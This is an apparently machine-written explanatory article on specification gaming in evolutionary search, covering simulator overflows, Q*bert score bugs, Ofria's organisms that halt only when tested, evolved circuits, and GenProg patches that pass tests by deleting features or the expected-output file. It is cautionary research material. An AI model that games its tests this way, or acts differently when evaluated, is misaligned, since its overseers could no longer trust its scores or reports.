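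In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how much pressure to apply to the drums. Feldt wanted a fast but safe stop, so his score penalised mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero like an old car's mileage counter. The simulator then calculated no stress and gave the controller a perfect score.

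Braking harder would normally make the score worse, so gradual improvement would not lead a search to this fault. Feldt's search probably found it quickly because many randomly generated programs brake far too hard. The collection does not describe how he repaired the simulator, but it reports that he went on to propose using evolutionary search to find bugs, which later helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

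Evolution can also exploit a fault in an opponent's program. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row competition on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output could name squares extremely far away. It was supposed to win by playing well, but it evolved to open with a very distant move. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. A grid a million squares wide and a million squares high has a trillion cells, more than any student's computer could have held in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would not have crashed this way.

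In the best documented case, *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could learn to play Atari games as well as newer methods. In each round, 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network played a game and were scored by the points they earned. The strategy then moved the network's 1.7 million parameters towards a weighted average of the best 50.

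In the game Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level while enemies give chase. One evolved network gathered some points and then stopped advancing through the level. It let an enemy come close, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life but earns enough points from the enemy's death to get it back, so the cycle can repeat. Lehman and colleagues instead describe a known bug in which the game does not count the lost life.

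Another network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score kept climbing. It reached nearly a million before time ran out, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers had not known of this bug, though they had worked on a different version.

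The bug did not work every time. The network scored low in 22 of 30 test games with different random starts. The best training run still averaged 263,242 points, consistent with scores of nearly a million in the other eight games. Two other runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and the best of three runs with a newer evolution strategy averaged 12,775. Anyone who saw only the best runs' averages could conclude that the older method was about twenty times as good. The case also shows that the averaging in an evolution strategy does not reliably prevent exploits.

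Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the game and its scoring unchanged. They list the bug among the method's discoveries, which is fair if the goal is to score points, but using it is an exploit if the goal is to learn to play Q\*bert.

### Distinguishable tests

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, during each simulated lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The score rewarded correct choices. Some networks scored well with almost no connections, ignoring most of what their sensors detected. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by refusing the next object after food and eating the next one after poison. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

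In that experiment, a pattern in the test made learning unnecessary. Charles Ofria's case is stranger, because his organisms evolved to behave differently in the test than outside it. His story also led Ostrowski to suggest a collection of such stories.

Ofria studied digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. There is no separate fitness function; organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. The system rewards organisms for performing certain tasks with the numbers they receive as input by running their code faster, which speeds up their copying. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent,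 the system deleted it.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise, which the screening should have prevented. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, unlike the main environment. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but replicated faster than their ancestors in the main population.

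Selection can produce this without any organism having information about the test or its purpose. Suppose a random mutation makes a program halt when it receives a particular set of inputs, which happen to be the test inputs. The mutation does almost no harm in the main population, where those inputs seldom occur, and it passes the screening, which removes only improvements. Later, one of the program's descendants evolves the ability to perform a task that makes it replicate 10% faster. Normally the test would detect the gain and the system would delete the mutant, but this one halts as soon as the test begins, so its measured replication rate is zero and it survives.

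Ordinary selection then spreads the faster organism's descendants. If they start as one in 1,000 of the population and keep their 10% advantage in each generation, they make up half of it after about 73 generations. The same halt also hides any further improvements in that lineage, so a single chance mutation can permanently disable the screening. Halting on those inputs was beneficial only because the screening removed every fast organism whose speed the test detected.

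The organisms needed no foresight, because the system had deleted the fast mutants that did not halt. Clune, however, tells the story to Software Engineering Daily as though the organisms had reasoned that passing the test would get them killed.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test by not performing it. It can then benefit from the task afterwards, and the system does not test its descendants again unless they mutate. Repeating the test would have made passing harder but not impossible. An organism that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts. One that performs it a tenth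 of the time would pass them about 35% of the time, though it would also benefit less from the task.

Ofria finally solved the problem by no longer relying on a separate test. The system tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population, and eliminated any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Halting in a test no longer helped an organism, because the system now measured the behaviour that Ofria wanted to control. He could do this because the main environment was a program that he could monitor continuously. Until a real aircraft brake is used in a landing, its designer has to rely on a separate test.

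### The limits of anecdotal evidence

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The Q\*bert case has published scores and videos, and Sims's and Krcah's falling creatures were also recorded on video. Together, the reports show that selection has exploited badly chosen measures, software faults and tests that could be recognized as tests, in experiments by competent researchers who were not looking for exploits.

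These reports cannot establish how often such exploits occur. The organisers asked for surprising stories, so researchers whose searches had behaved as intended had nothing to submit. Not all of the 90 submissions described exploits, and nobody knows how many experiments they were drawn from. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people can report only the exploits they notice. Feldt became suspicious because his controllers were nearly perfect, and Krcah's cheating jumpers stood out because they scored almost ten times higher. A researcher might easily mistake an exploit that added 5% to the score for ordinary progress.

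Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the number and variety of examples suggest surprise is common. Clune goes further in the interview, calling poor results from badly chosen rewards "almost a daily occurrence" in the field. The researchers' experience gives these estimates some weight, but a selection of the best stories cannot confirm them. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, but note that it too would depend on self-reports.

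The details are also less certain than the main events. In the same interview, Clune calls the five-in-a-row game "connect four", and the host says that the falling creatures were supposed to somersault, although Sims wanted them to walk. Writing the stories down helps, but the two written accounts of Q\*bert disagree about the lost life. The collection attributes Feldt's perfect scores to "floating point overflow", but in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that is too large becomes infinity, not zero, so the exact fault is unclear. The organisers describe the collection as fact-checked, but the contributors may be the only witnesses to episodes that nobody published at the time.

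The reports are even weaker evidence about remedies. Krcah's second measure, the physicists' first patch and Ofria's random inputs each dealt with one exploit, but another followed. Most of the stories end when the researchers were satisfied with the result, and they would have been just as satisfied if they had missed an exploit. None of the stories compares many runs of the same search with and without a safeguard.

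Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look for loopholes in their own designs as an adversary would, and to watch simulated solutions regularly. Someone watching will quickly notice a robot that walks up a wall, but watching would have helped Ofria less, because an organism that halts in the test looks much like one with an ordinary harmful mutation. He noticed the problem only because he also tracked replication rates in the main population, which rose when they should have stayed level.

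## Evolved circuits and robots tested outside their evaluation

Ofria detected the exploit because he could observe his organisms in two environments. Researchers can similarly test an evolved physical device under conditions different from those it evolved in and measure how much performance it loses. The baseline should be a fresh test in the original conditions, since the winning score probably includes some luck. Any loss from that baseline shows that the device relied on something in the original conditions, though finding out what can take much more work.

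### Thompson's tone discriminator

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not allow it a clock, or the resistors and capacitors that an engineer might otherwise use to time the input. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, whose cells respond in a few nanoseconds, while the waves' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

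Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of the cells. The computer loaded it into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness function was

F = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ about 0.7% apart so that a circuit that only passed its input to its output would score zero. When the constants were equal, small frequency effects in the measuring equipment gave these useless circuits a score above zero, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier evaluator also failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below the chip's logic threshold, and so did not reward small improvements.

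The search tested 50 candidates per generation, at five seconds each, and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The best of the initial random circuits output a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying the input. The last stray pulses had disappeared by about generation 4,100, and the final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

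To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing a few of them caused only a small delay or an occasional unwanted pulse, but fixing another, whose output was connected to nothing, severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

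He then tested the circuit at other temperatures. During evolution the chip's case had stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When he heated the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small part of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. These errors are understandable, since the circuit's only clock was the natural behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

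Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations there, the search recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this population back, its best circuit also got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

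Popular retellings, such as one reposted under the title *genetic fpga*, say the circuit used 37 cells and did not work reliably on other chips. The 1996 paper reports 32 cells and describes no test on a second chip, though Thompson expected problems on other chips because delays and capacitances vary slightly from chip to chip. The measured losses were modest and came from a single evolved population.

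### Oscillators that depended on the laboratory

Paul Layzell, who also worked at the University of Sussex, encountered much stronger dependence on the surroundings. He evolved circuits on a board of electronically controlled switches that could connect ten transistors in any combination. The goal was a steady 25 kHz oscillation without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the fitness function as

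fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

when the frequency f is above 60 Hz, and simply a otherwise. Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor rewards one close to the target. Amplitude was not the point of the exercise, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell rewarded any output, even noise, to get the search started. The 60 Hz limit was there to exclude hum from the mains, which is 50 Hz in Britain.

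Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had anticipated interference from the mains hum but not from the computers. The amplitude term probably helped the search find these circuits, since amplifying any signal more strongly raised the score.

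Even the working oscillators were fragile. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading the circuit restarted them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. They may therefore have depended on electric charge left behind by that sequence. In earlier experiments, some circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to ground, so they would have appeared to work when inspected with it, but they failed when Layzell unplugged it.

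### When a quirk is a legitimate resource

Whether a physical quirk is an exploit depends on where the device has to work. Thompson's circuit uses an interaction between neighbouring cells that is part of the chip itself. That is fine if the designer needs one circuit, on that chip, at room temperature, and the interaction may be why so few cells were enough. But if the designer wants a configuration to load into thousands of chips, the same circuit may be an exploit, because its score on one chip is weak evidence of how it would perform on the others.

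The circuit that depended on an oscilloscope is a borderline case. Supplying an oscilloscope with every circuit would be impractical, but the circuit worked in a simulation that replaced the instrument with a simple resistance. If a real resistor also worked, it could replace the oscilloscope as an ordinary component. The radio receivers are harder to fix because without the nearby computers they have no 25 kHz signal to amplify.

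Layzell's circuits count as failures only because he wanted oscillators. Bird and Layzell value them as rare examples of devices that built a new kind of sensor without anyone specifying what to sense. They compare them with a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which metal threads grew through a chemical solution. By rewarding it with more electric current, Pask trained it in about half a day to distinguish tones of 50 and 100 Hz. Pask wanted a sensor for sound, so his device did what he was rewarding it for, unlike Layzell's circuits. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003) proposes using devices that build their own sensors in interactive artworks, where unexpected behaviour is welcome.

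Bird and Layzell acknowledge that circuits that use very particular conditions do not always generalise well. They also warn that restricting the search to conventional designs, though it would make the circuits easier to understand, would give up the possible benefits of unconventional ones. A designer can leave the search some freedom to find unconventional designs by stating the operating conditions in advance (temperatures, supply voltages, replacement parts) and testing the circuits across them.

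### Selecting across several conditions

At the end of the 1996 paper, Thompson proposed including such conditions in the evaluation. Each candidate would run on about ten FPGAs from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and its score would reflect how well it performed on all of them. The chips could run at the same time, so this would not slow the search. He returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

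Thompson was encouraged by how quickly the search adapted to a new region of the chip. This is weaker support than it looks, because he does not report any single circuit that was perfect in both regions, and the population may have specialised again.

The result would also depend on how the evaluator combines the ten scores. Suppose one circuit scores 1 on nine chips and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 0.88 on all ten. The first ranks higher by average score, at 0.90, though it is useless on one chip. The second ranks higher by lowest score, but under that rule an early circuit that works on only some of the chips gets no credit, so the search may never get started. A designer could begin with the average and switch to the lowest score later.

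Ten chips are also a small sample. A circuit that fails on one chip in 20 has about a 60% chance of working on all ten chips chosen at random. Success is even weaker evidence if the circuit evolved on those same ten chips for thousands of generations, because it may be overfitted to them. Checking for overfitting requires testing the circuit on chips that weren't used during evolution.

### The reality gap and noise in simulators

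Robots are slow to test, so most researchers evolve robot controllers in simulation. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a design moves from simulation to a physical robot. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. Simulator bugs, like those behind the impossibly fast swimmers, are one cause of the gap. Another is that even a simulator without bugs omits parts of the physical world.

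In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how much random noise a simulator should include. They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, using measurements of its motors and sensors. They evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. The simulator had either no noise, the level measured on the real robot, or twice that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, and each run had 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials each. A run took an hour or less in simulation, but would have needed about 11 hours of driving on the real robot.

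The researchers then loaded the evolved controllers into the real robot and gave marks out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance, average (range) | Light seeking, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 (4–8) | 5.6 (4–8) |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 (7–9) | 7.8 (6–10) |
| Twice the measured level | 6.8 (5–8) | 5.4 (2–7) |

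Realistic noise gave the best results on both tasks. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because the ranges overlap and the researchers assigned the marks by eye. The individual failures are more informative because the researchers could explain them.

One controller that evolved in a simulation without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, which took the simulated robot around the room indefinitely. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the route. It hit objects because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

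A search can also exploit too much noise in the simulator. One light seeker from the double-noise runs had a sensor on each side that drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to trigger their wheels. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. This seldom happened on the real robot, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall. It scored 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for the match between simulation and reality.

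Adding more noise is therefore not always safer. A designer can instead vary particular features of the simulator from trial to trial, such as floor friction or each sensor's strength, so that a controller that relies on one exact value does badly on average. This helps only with features the designer has thought of.

None of the evolved controllers behaved completely differently in reality, so Brooks's prediction was too pessimistic for this robot. Jakobi and colleagues caution that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than many other robots, and that their approach would quickly become less practical for more complex interactions. They also cite Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi, whose Khepera controllers transferred badly from simulation but became robust after a few more generations on the real robot.

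### Selecting for predicted transfer

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) describe another approach, in which the search accounts for the simulator's limits. A "transferability function" uses a description of a candidate to score how well the simulator matches reality for that candidate. Testing a few candidates on the real robot provides the data to estimate this function for the rest. The search can then select for predicted transfer as well as simulated performance. It needs both, because selecting for transfer alone could favor a robot that stands still, which will usually transfer perfectly.

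Suppose three ways of walking cover 100, 80 and 50 cm in simulation, but 20, 75 and 90 cm on the real robot. A search that uses only the simulator chooses the first, which is the worst in reality. If the search also considers how well each gait transfers to the robot, the second looks much better, because the simulator is wrong by only 5 cm. But the search can also exploit errors in predicted transfer. A candidate unlike any of those tried on the robot may get a high predicted transfer by mistake, so the researcher has to keep testing promising candidates on the robot as the search finds new kinds of gait.

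A design that transfers well to one real setting may still perform poorly in another. Pinville, Koos and colleagues, in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2011), distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with conditions close to those used in the evaluation, from broader generalisation. For example, a walking robot that copes with slightly more friction may still fall on a slope.

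Selecting for transfer can also eliminate good solutions. The third way of walking in the example works best on the real robot, but the search would discard it because it has a lower simulated score than the second and a larger mismatch. It may work so well because of some real property of the robot's legs that the simulator leaves out. Thompson's search could use this kind of quirk because it ran on the chip itself.

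## Experiments with withheld tests and shifted benchmarks

Researchers can run evolved software on held-out tests to see how it performs outside its original evaluation, as Thompson did for his circuit by other means. Software is quick to test, so they can check hundreds of results and count the failures, which anecdotes do not allow. Researchers have made such counts for automated program repair, where a search selects patches for faulty programs, and for nature-inspired algorithms, where researchers and journals select the algorithms.

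### How GenProg evolves a patch

A program-repair tool searches for a change to a faulty program, called a patch, that removes the fault. GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and two colleagues introduced in 2009, does this by genetic programming for programs written in C. The user supplies the program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others pass and show what the program should keep doing. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe the search as follows:

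1. GenProg records which parts of the program run during the failing tests and makes its changes there.
2. It creates a population of random patches. They can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program, since code that is wrong in one place is often right in another.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests, and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It favours the better patches, recombines and mutates them, and repeats until a patch passes every test or the time runs out.

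The score doesn't measure behavior that the tests leave out. Researchers therefore call a patch "plausible" if the patched program passes all the tests, and "correct" only if the program behaves as its developers intended.

### Passing the tests without repairing the program

Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, collected cases in which GenProg's patches passed the tests without properly repairing the program. One of GenProg's first subjects was a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The server had five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, but none needed POST to work, so GenProg could pass them all after removing POST altogether. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting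 program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program output nothing, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

Other patches interfered with the evaluator. One set of tests compared the program's output with a file of expected output, and a patch passed by deleting that file and producing no output. Lehman and colleagues add that the deletion gave every other candidate a perfect score. Sims's falling towers had to outbreed their rivals, but this exploit changed every candidate's score at once, and from then on there were no differences in score for selection to act on. Restoring the file from a clean copy before each evaluation would have confined the damage to one candidate.

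In another project, the evaluator limited processor time to catch infinite loops, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using almost no processor time. Other candidates filled the computer's memory until the operating system began killing other programs, including GenProg, or sent so many emails that Amazon suspected the researchers of spamming. Filling memory and sending emails probably didn't improve the candidates' scores. These cases show the danger of running randomly altered code without isolating it, which is a separate problem from flawed scoring.

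Weimer suggests asking, for every test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. For example, a test that passes when a certain error message is absent will accept a program that prints nothing. These questions take minutes to answer, but they would not have prevented the web server from losing POST, because a program without POST is neither empty nor obviously broken.

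### Re-examining the published repairs

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) made GenProg well known by reporting that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reapplied the published patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. They also examined patches from RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches without randomness.

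| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (deletes code only) | 105 | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, no patch gave the right output even on the inputs that GenProg had used for selection. GenProg accepted these patches because its evaluator was faulty. Nearly all the test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. The developers of PHP, a programming language, wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg's evaluator ran it on the patched version of PHP, so each candidate ran the script that was testing it. The evaluator also read only part of the status code that a program returns when it ends, and could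 count a crash as a pass. Of the 28 PHP bugs that GenProg had supposedly fixed, only 5 had a patch that actually passed.

Another 16 bugs had patches that passed the tests but were wrong. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so the easiest way to pass was to remove the feature. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an early exit. One patch removed a safety check from libtiff and reopened a vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

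Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, for instance by deleting a statement or making a function return early. It did at least as well as the other three tools, as the table shows. A method that cannot do the intended job is a useful control for any evaluator, because if it scores as well as a method that supposedly can, the score does not measure how well the job is done.

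The researchers also reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, using a repaired evaluator and new tests that the wrong patches failed. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests to exclude those patches, it found no more.

There are two likely reasons. First, good patches may have been missing from the space GenProg searched. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's space. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) likewise reports that, for bugs where the older tools had found only wrong patches, the correct patches from SPR and its successor Prophet were outside the older tools' search spaces. Stricter tests can remove exploits from a search, but they cannot add good candidates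 to its search space. Second, the score gave little guidance. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed all but one, and a half-finished repair scored no better than no repair. That fits the report that RSRepair's random search found patches faster than GenProg did.

Long and Martin Rinard, two of the four researchers behind the re-examination, also developed SPR, so they had an interest in the outcome. However, for every patch they called wrong, they published a test case that exposes the fault, which leaves little room for bias. Their count of 105 is a less reliable measure of what GenProg could do, because 36 of the "bugs" were deliberate changes of function that the tool was asked to reproduce.

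### Repairs measured on withheld tests

Smith and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in the same year. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for a first programming course, such as one that finds the middle of three numbers. Each task had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description. A program called KLEE generated most of the other, choosing inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution. The researchers let the repair tools use one set and withheld the other.

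In the main experiment, the tools tried to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, using those tests to guide the search. The researchers made 62,240 repair attempts with each tool, varying the random seed and the share of the tests it could use. GenProg found a plausible patch, meaning one that passed all the tests used in the search, for 60% of the faulty programs. The median plausible patch passed only 75% of the withheld tests, and the average was 69%. RSRepair, which the study calls by its original name, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and an average of 72%.

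An unpatched program often passes many of the withheld tests, so a patched program's score of 75% is meaningful only in comparison with its score before the repair. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were at least as likely to break withheld tests as to fix them. A user who saw only the original tests would have counted every one of these patches as a success.

More complete test sets led to better patches, though the relationship was loose. Where the tests came from mattered more. Patches that GenProg evolved on the instructor's tests did much better on KLEE's tests than patches evolved on KLEE's tests did on the instructor's, even though KLEE's tests covered every branch of the model solution. Branch coverage ensures that each piece of the model solution runs at least once, but it doesn't ensure that a quite different program passing the same tests does what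 the assignment asks.

Shortening the patches afterwards did not reduce the overfitting, and combining several patches for the same bug helped only slightly.

The students overfitted too. They could submit their work as often as they liked, and each time learned only how many of the instructor's tests it passed. When Smith and colleagues compared the students' own fixes with those of the tools, the tools did no worse. Le, Thung and colleagues found in 2018 that tools also overfit when they derive a patch by logical analysis of the program's behaviour instead of by trial and error. In all these cases, the work counts as finished once it passes an incomplete set of tests.

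The percentages may not carry over to professional software, because beginners wrote the programs and the instructor's versions were only 13 to 24 lines long. The re-examination of GenProg's published patches partly addresses this limitation, and its results were worse.

### What later work found

These two studies changed how the field judges a repair. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports that researchers had mostly counted plausible patches before then and seldom measured correctness. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes the two methods that replaced this count. Some researchers inspect their own and their competitors' patches by hand, which depends on judging both fairly. Others run separately generated tests, which catch only the errors they trigger.

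Giving the search itself more tests has had limited success. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried this on 224 bugs in Java programs. The additional tests often led to a different patch but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones, much as in the GenProg reruns. Other researchers have built tools that generate inputs to expose wrong patches, or that use machine learning to predict from a patch's code whether it is correct.

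In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defend some of its patches that delete code. One patch stopped an attack on OpenLDAP, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop. The patched program could no longer handle request tags above 127, which the developers' own fix allowed, but the software defines only 30 tags, so in practice the two fixes behaved identically. Another patch closed a security hole in PHP by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they replayed past traffic through a web server with this patch, the share of PHP requests that came out differently was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Such a patch may be what the operator wants if an attack is under way and nobody is available to write a proper fix.

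The argument is reasonable for those cases, but it depends on somebody knowing what the deleted code was for. The OpenLDAP patch would presumably have passed the same tests even if the software had defined 200 tags.

Overfitted patches matter less when a programmer reviews them, but they still do harm. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which programmers tried to fix bugs with the help of suggested patches. Correct suggestions greatly improved their chances of success, while overfitted ones reduced them by a smaller amount. From conversations with developers in industry, Le Goues and colleagues also have the impression that people have become more willing to accept slightly wrong suggestions and tidy them up since tools such as ChatGPT arrived. Newer repair tools based on machine learning still use incomplete tests to judge their patches.

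### Benchmarks with the answer in the middle

Researchers usually show how well a new optimisation algorithm works by running it on standard mathematical functions and reporting how close it gets to each function's lowest value. Many of the best-known functions have their lowest point at the centre of the search space, where every coordinate is zero.

The simplest benchmark function is the sum of squares, x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀² in ten dimensions, with every coordinate between −100 and 100. Consider a procedure that only halves every coordinate at each step and never uses the function's value. If it starts with five coordinates at 100 and five at −100, the function's value is 100,000. Each step divides that value by four, so after 22 steps it is below 0.00000001, which most researchers would call solved. If the lowest point is moved to (3, 3, …, 3), the function becomes (x₁ − 3)² + … + (x₁₀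 − 3)². The same procedure still approaches zero, where each coordinate contributes 3² = 9 and the function's value is 90.

A published method can contain something similar to this procedure in a less obvious form. Suppose a method creates new candidates by multiplying the coordinates of the best one so far by random numbers between −1 and 1. This pulls every coordinate towards zero, although it looks like a search near a good solution. A designer who tries several rules and keeps the one with the best benchmark results could easily adopt it without noticing why it works.

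The point that such a method finds is a genuine solution, because the sum of squares is lowest at zero, whereas a patch that deletes POST is itself defective. Researchers, reviewers and editors make a mistake when they take the result as evidence that the algorithm will find good solutions elsewhere. They are selecting among algorithms, with the benchmark as the fitness function.

### The shifted-function test

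Jakub Kůdela, of Brno University of Technology, described this flaw in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) then tested 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022. Kůdela ran each method 20 times on each of 13 standard functions in 30 dimensions, with at most 50,000 evaluations per run. He then shifted every function by 10% of the width of the search space and repeated the runs. A small shift should barely affect an unbiased method, because the function keeps its shape.

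For each function, he divided the average error after the shift by the average error before it, counting any error below 0.00000001 as 0.00000001. He then took the geometric mean of the 13 ratios, which limits the influence of one extreme ratio, and classed a method as biased towards the centre if the mean was above 10.

The errors on Rastrigin and Ackley, two functions with many local optima, show how much the shift can affect results. Differential evolution is a standard method from 1997, L-SHADE is a much stronger descendant, and the Runge Kutta optimiser dates from 2021.

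| Method | Rastrigin, original | Rastrigin, shifted | Ackley, original | Ackley, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 398 | 398 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| L-SHADE | 10.8 | 11.0 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000003 |
| Runge Kutta optimiser | solved | 29.9 | solved | 2.86 |

On the original 13 functions, the Runge Kutta optimiser beat L-SHADE on six, tied on four and lost on three. On the shifted versions, it lost on all 13. Its geometric mean was about 74,000, while the other two methods had means close to 1. One of the 13 functions served as a control because its lowest point was already far from the centre before the shift. The Runge Kutta optimiser did about equally well on both versions of that function, as expected if a pull towards the centre explains its results on the others.

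Kůdela found this bias in 47 of the 90 methods. The total hardly depends on the threshold he chose, since 37 of the 47 had means above 1,000. None of the 23 methods from before 2012 was biased, compared with 13 of the 28 from 2012 to 2018 and 34 of the 39 from 2019 onwards. Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and particle swarm optimisation all had means close to 1. The grey wolf optimiser is similar to particle swarm optimisation but had a mean of about 890,000, so even a small difference between two methods can greatly affect their results on a flawed benchmark.

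These figures may not hold for published methods in general, because Kůdela took his methods from a Python library and a public code collection, which are not a random sample of the literature. A bias could also come from the code instead of the published method. In addition, the test detects only biases that make a method do worse after the shift. One memetic algorithm (an evolutionary method combined with local search) did about 600 times better, which suggests that its results depend on the location of the optimum in some other way.

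He concludes that further work on the biased methods is futile because they cannot count as efficient. His data support a weaker conclusion. The Runge Kutta optimiser still had a lower error than differential evolution on 11 of the 13 shifted functions. It is a passable method with heavily inflated benchmark results, and a researcher would need the shifted scores to know that. Still, there seems to be little reason to choose it over L-SHADE.

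### How biased methods spread

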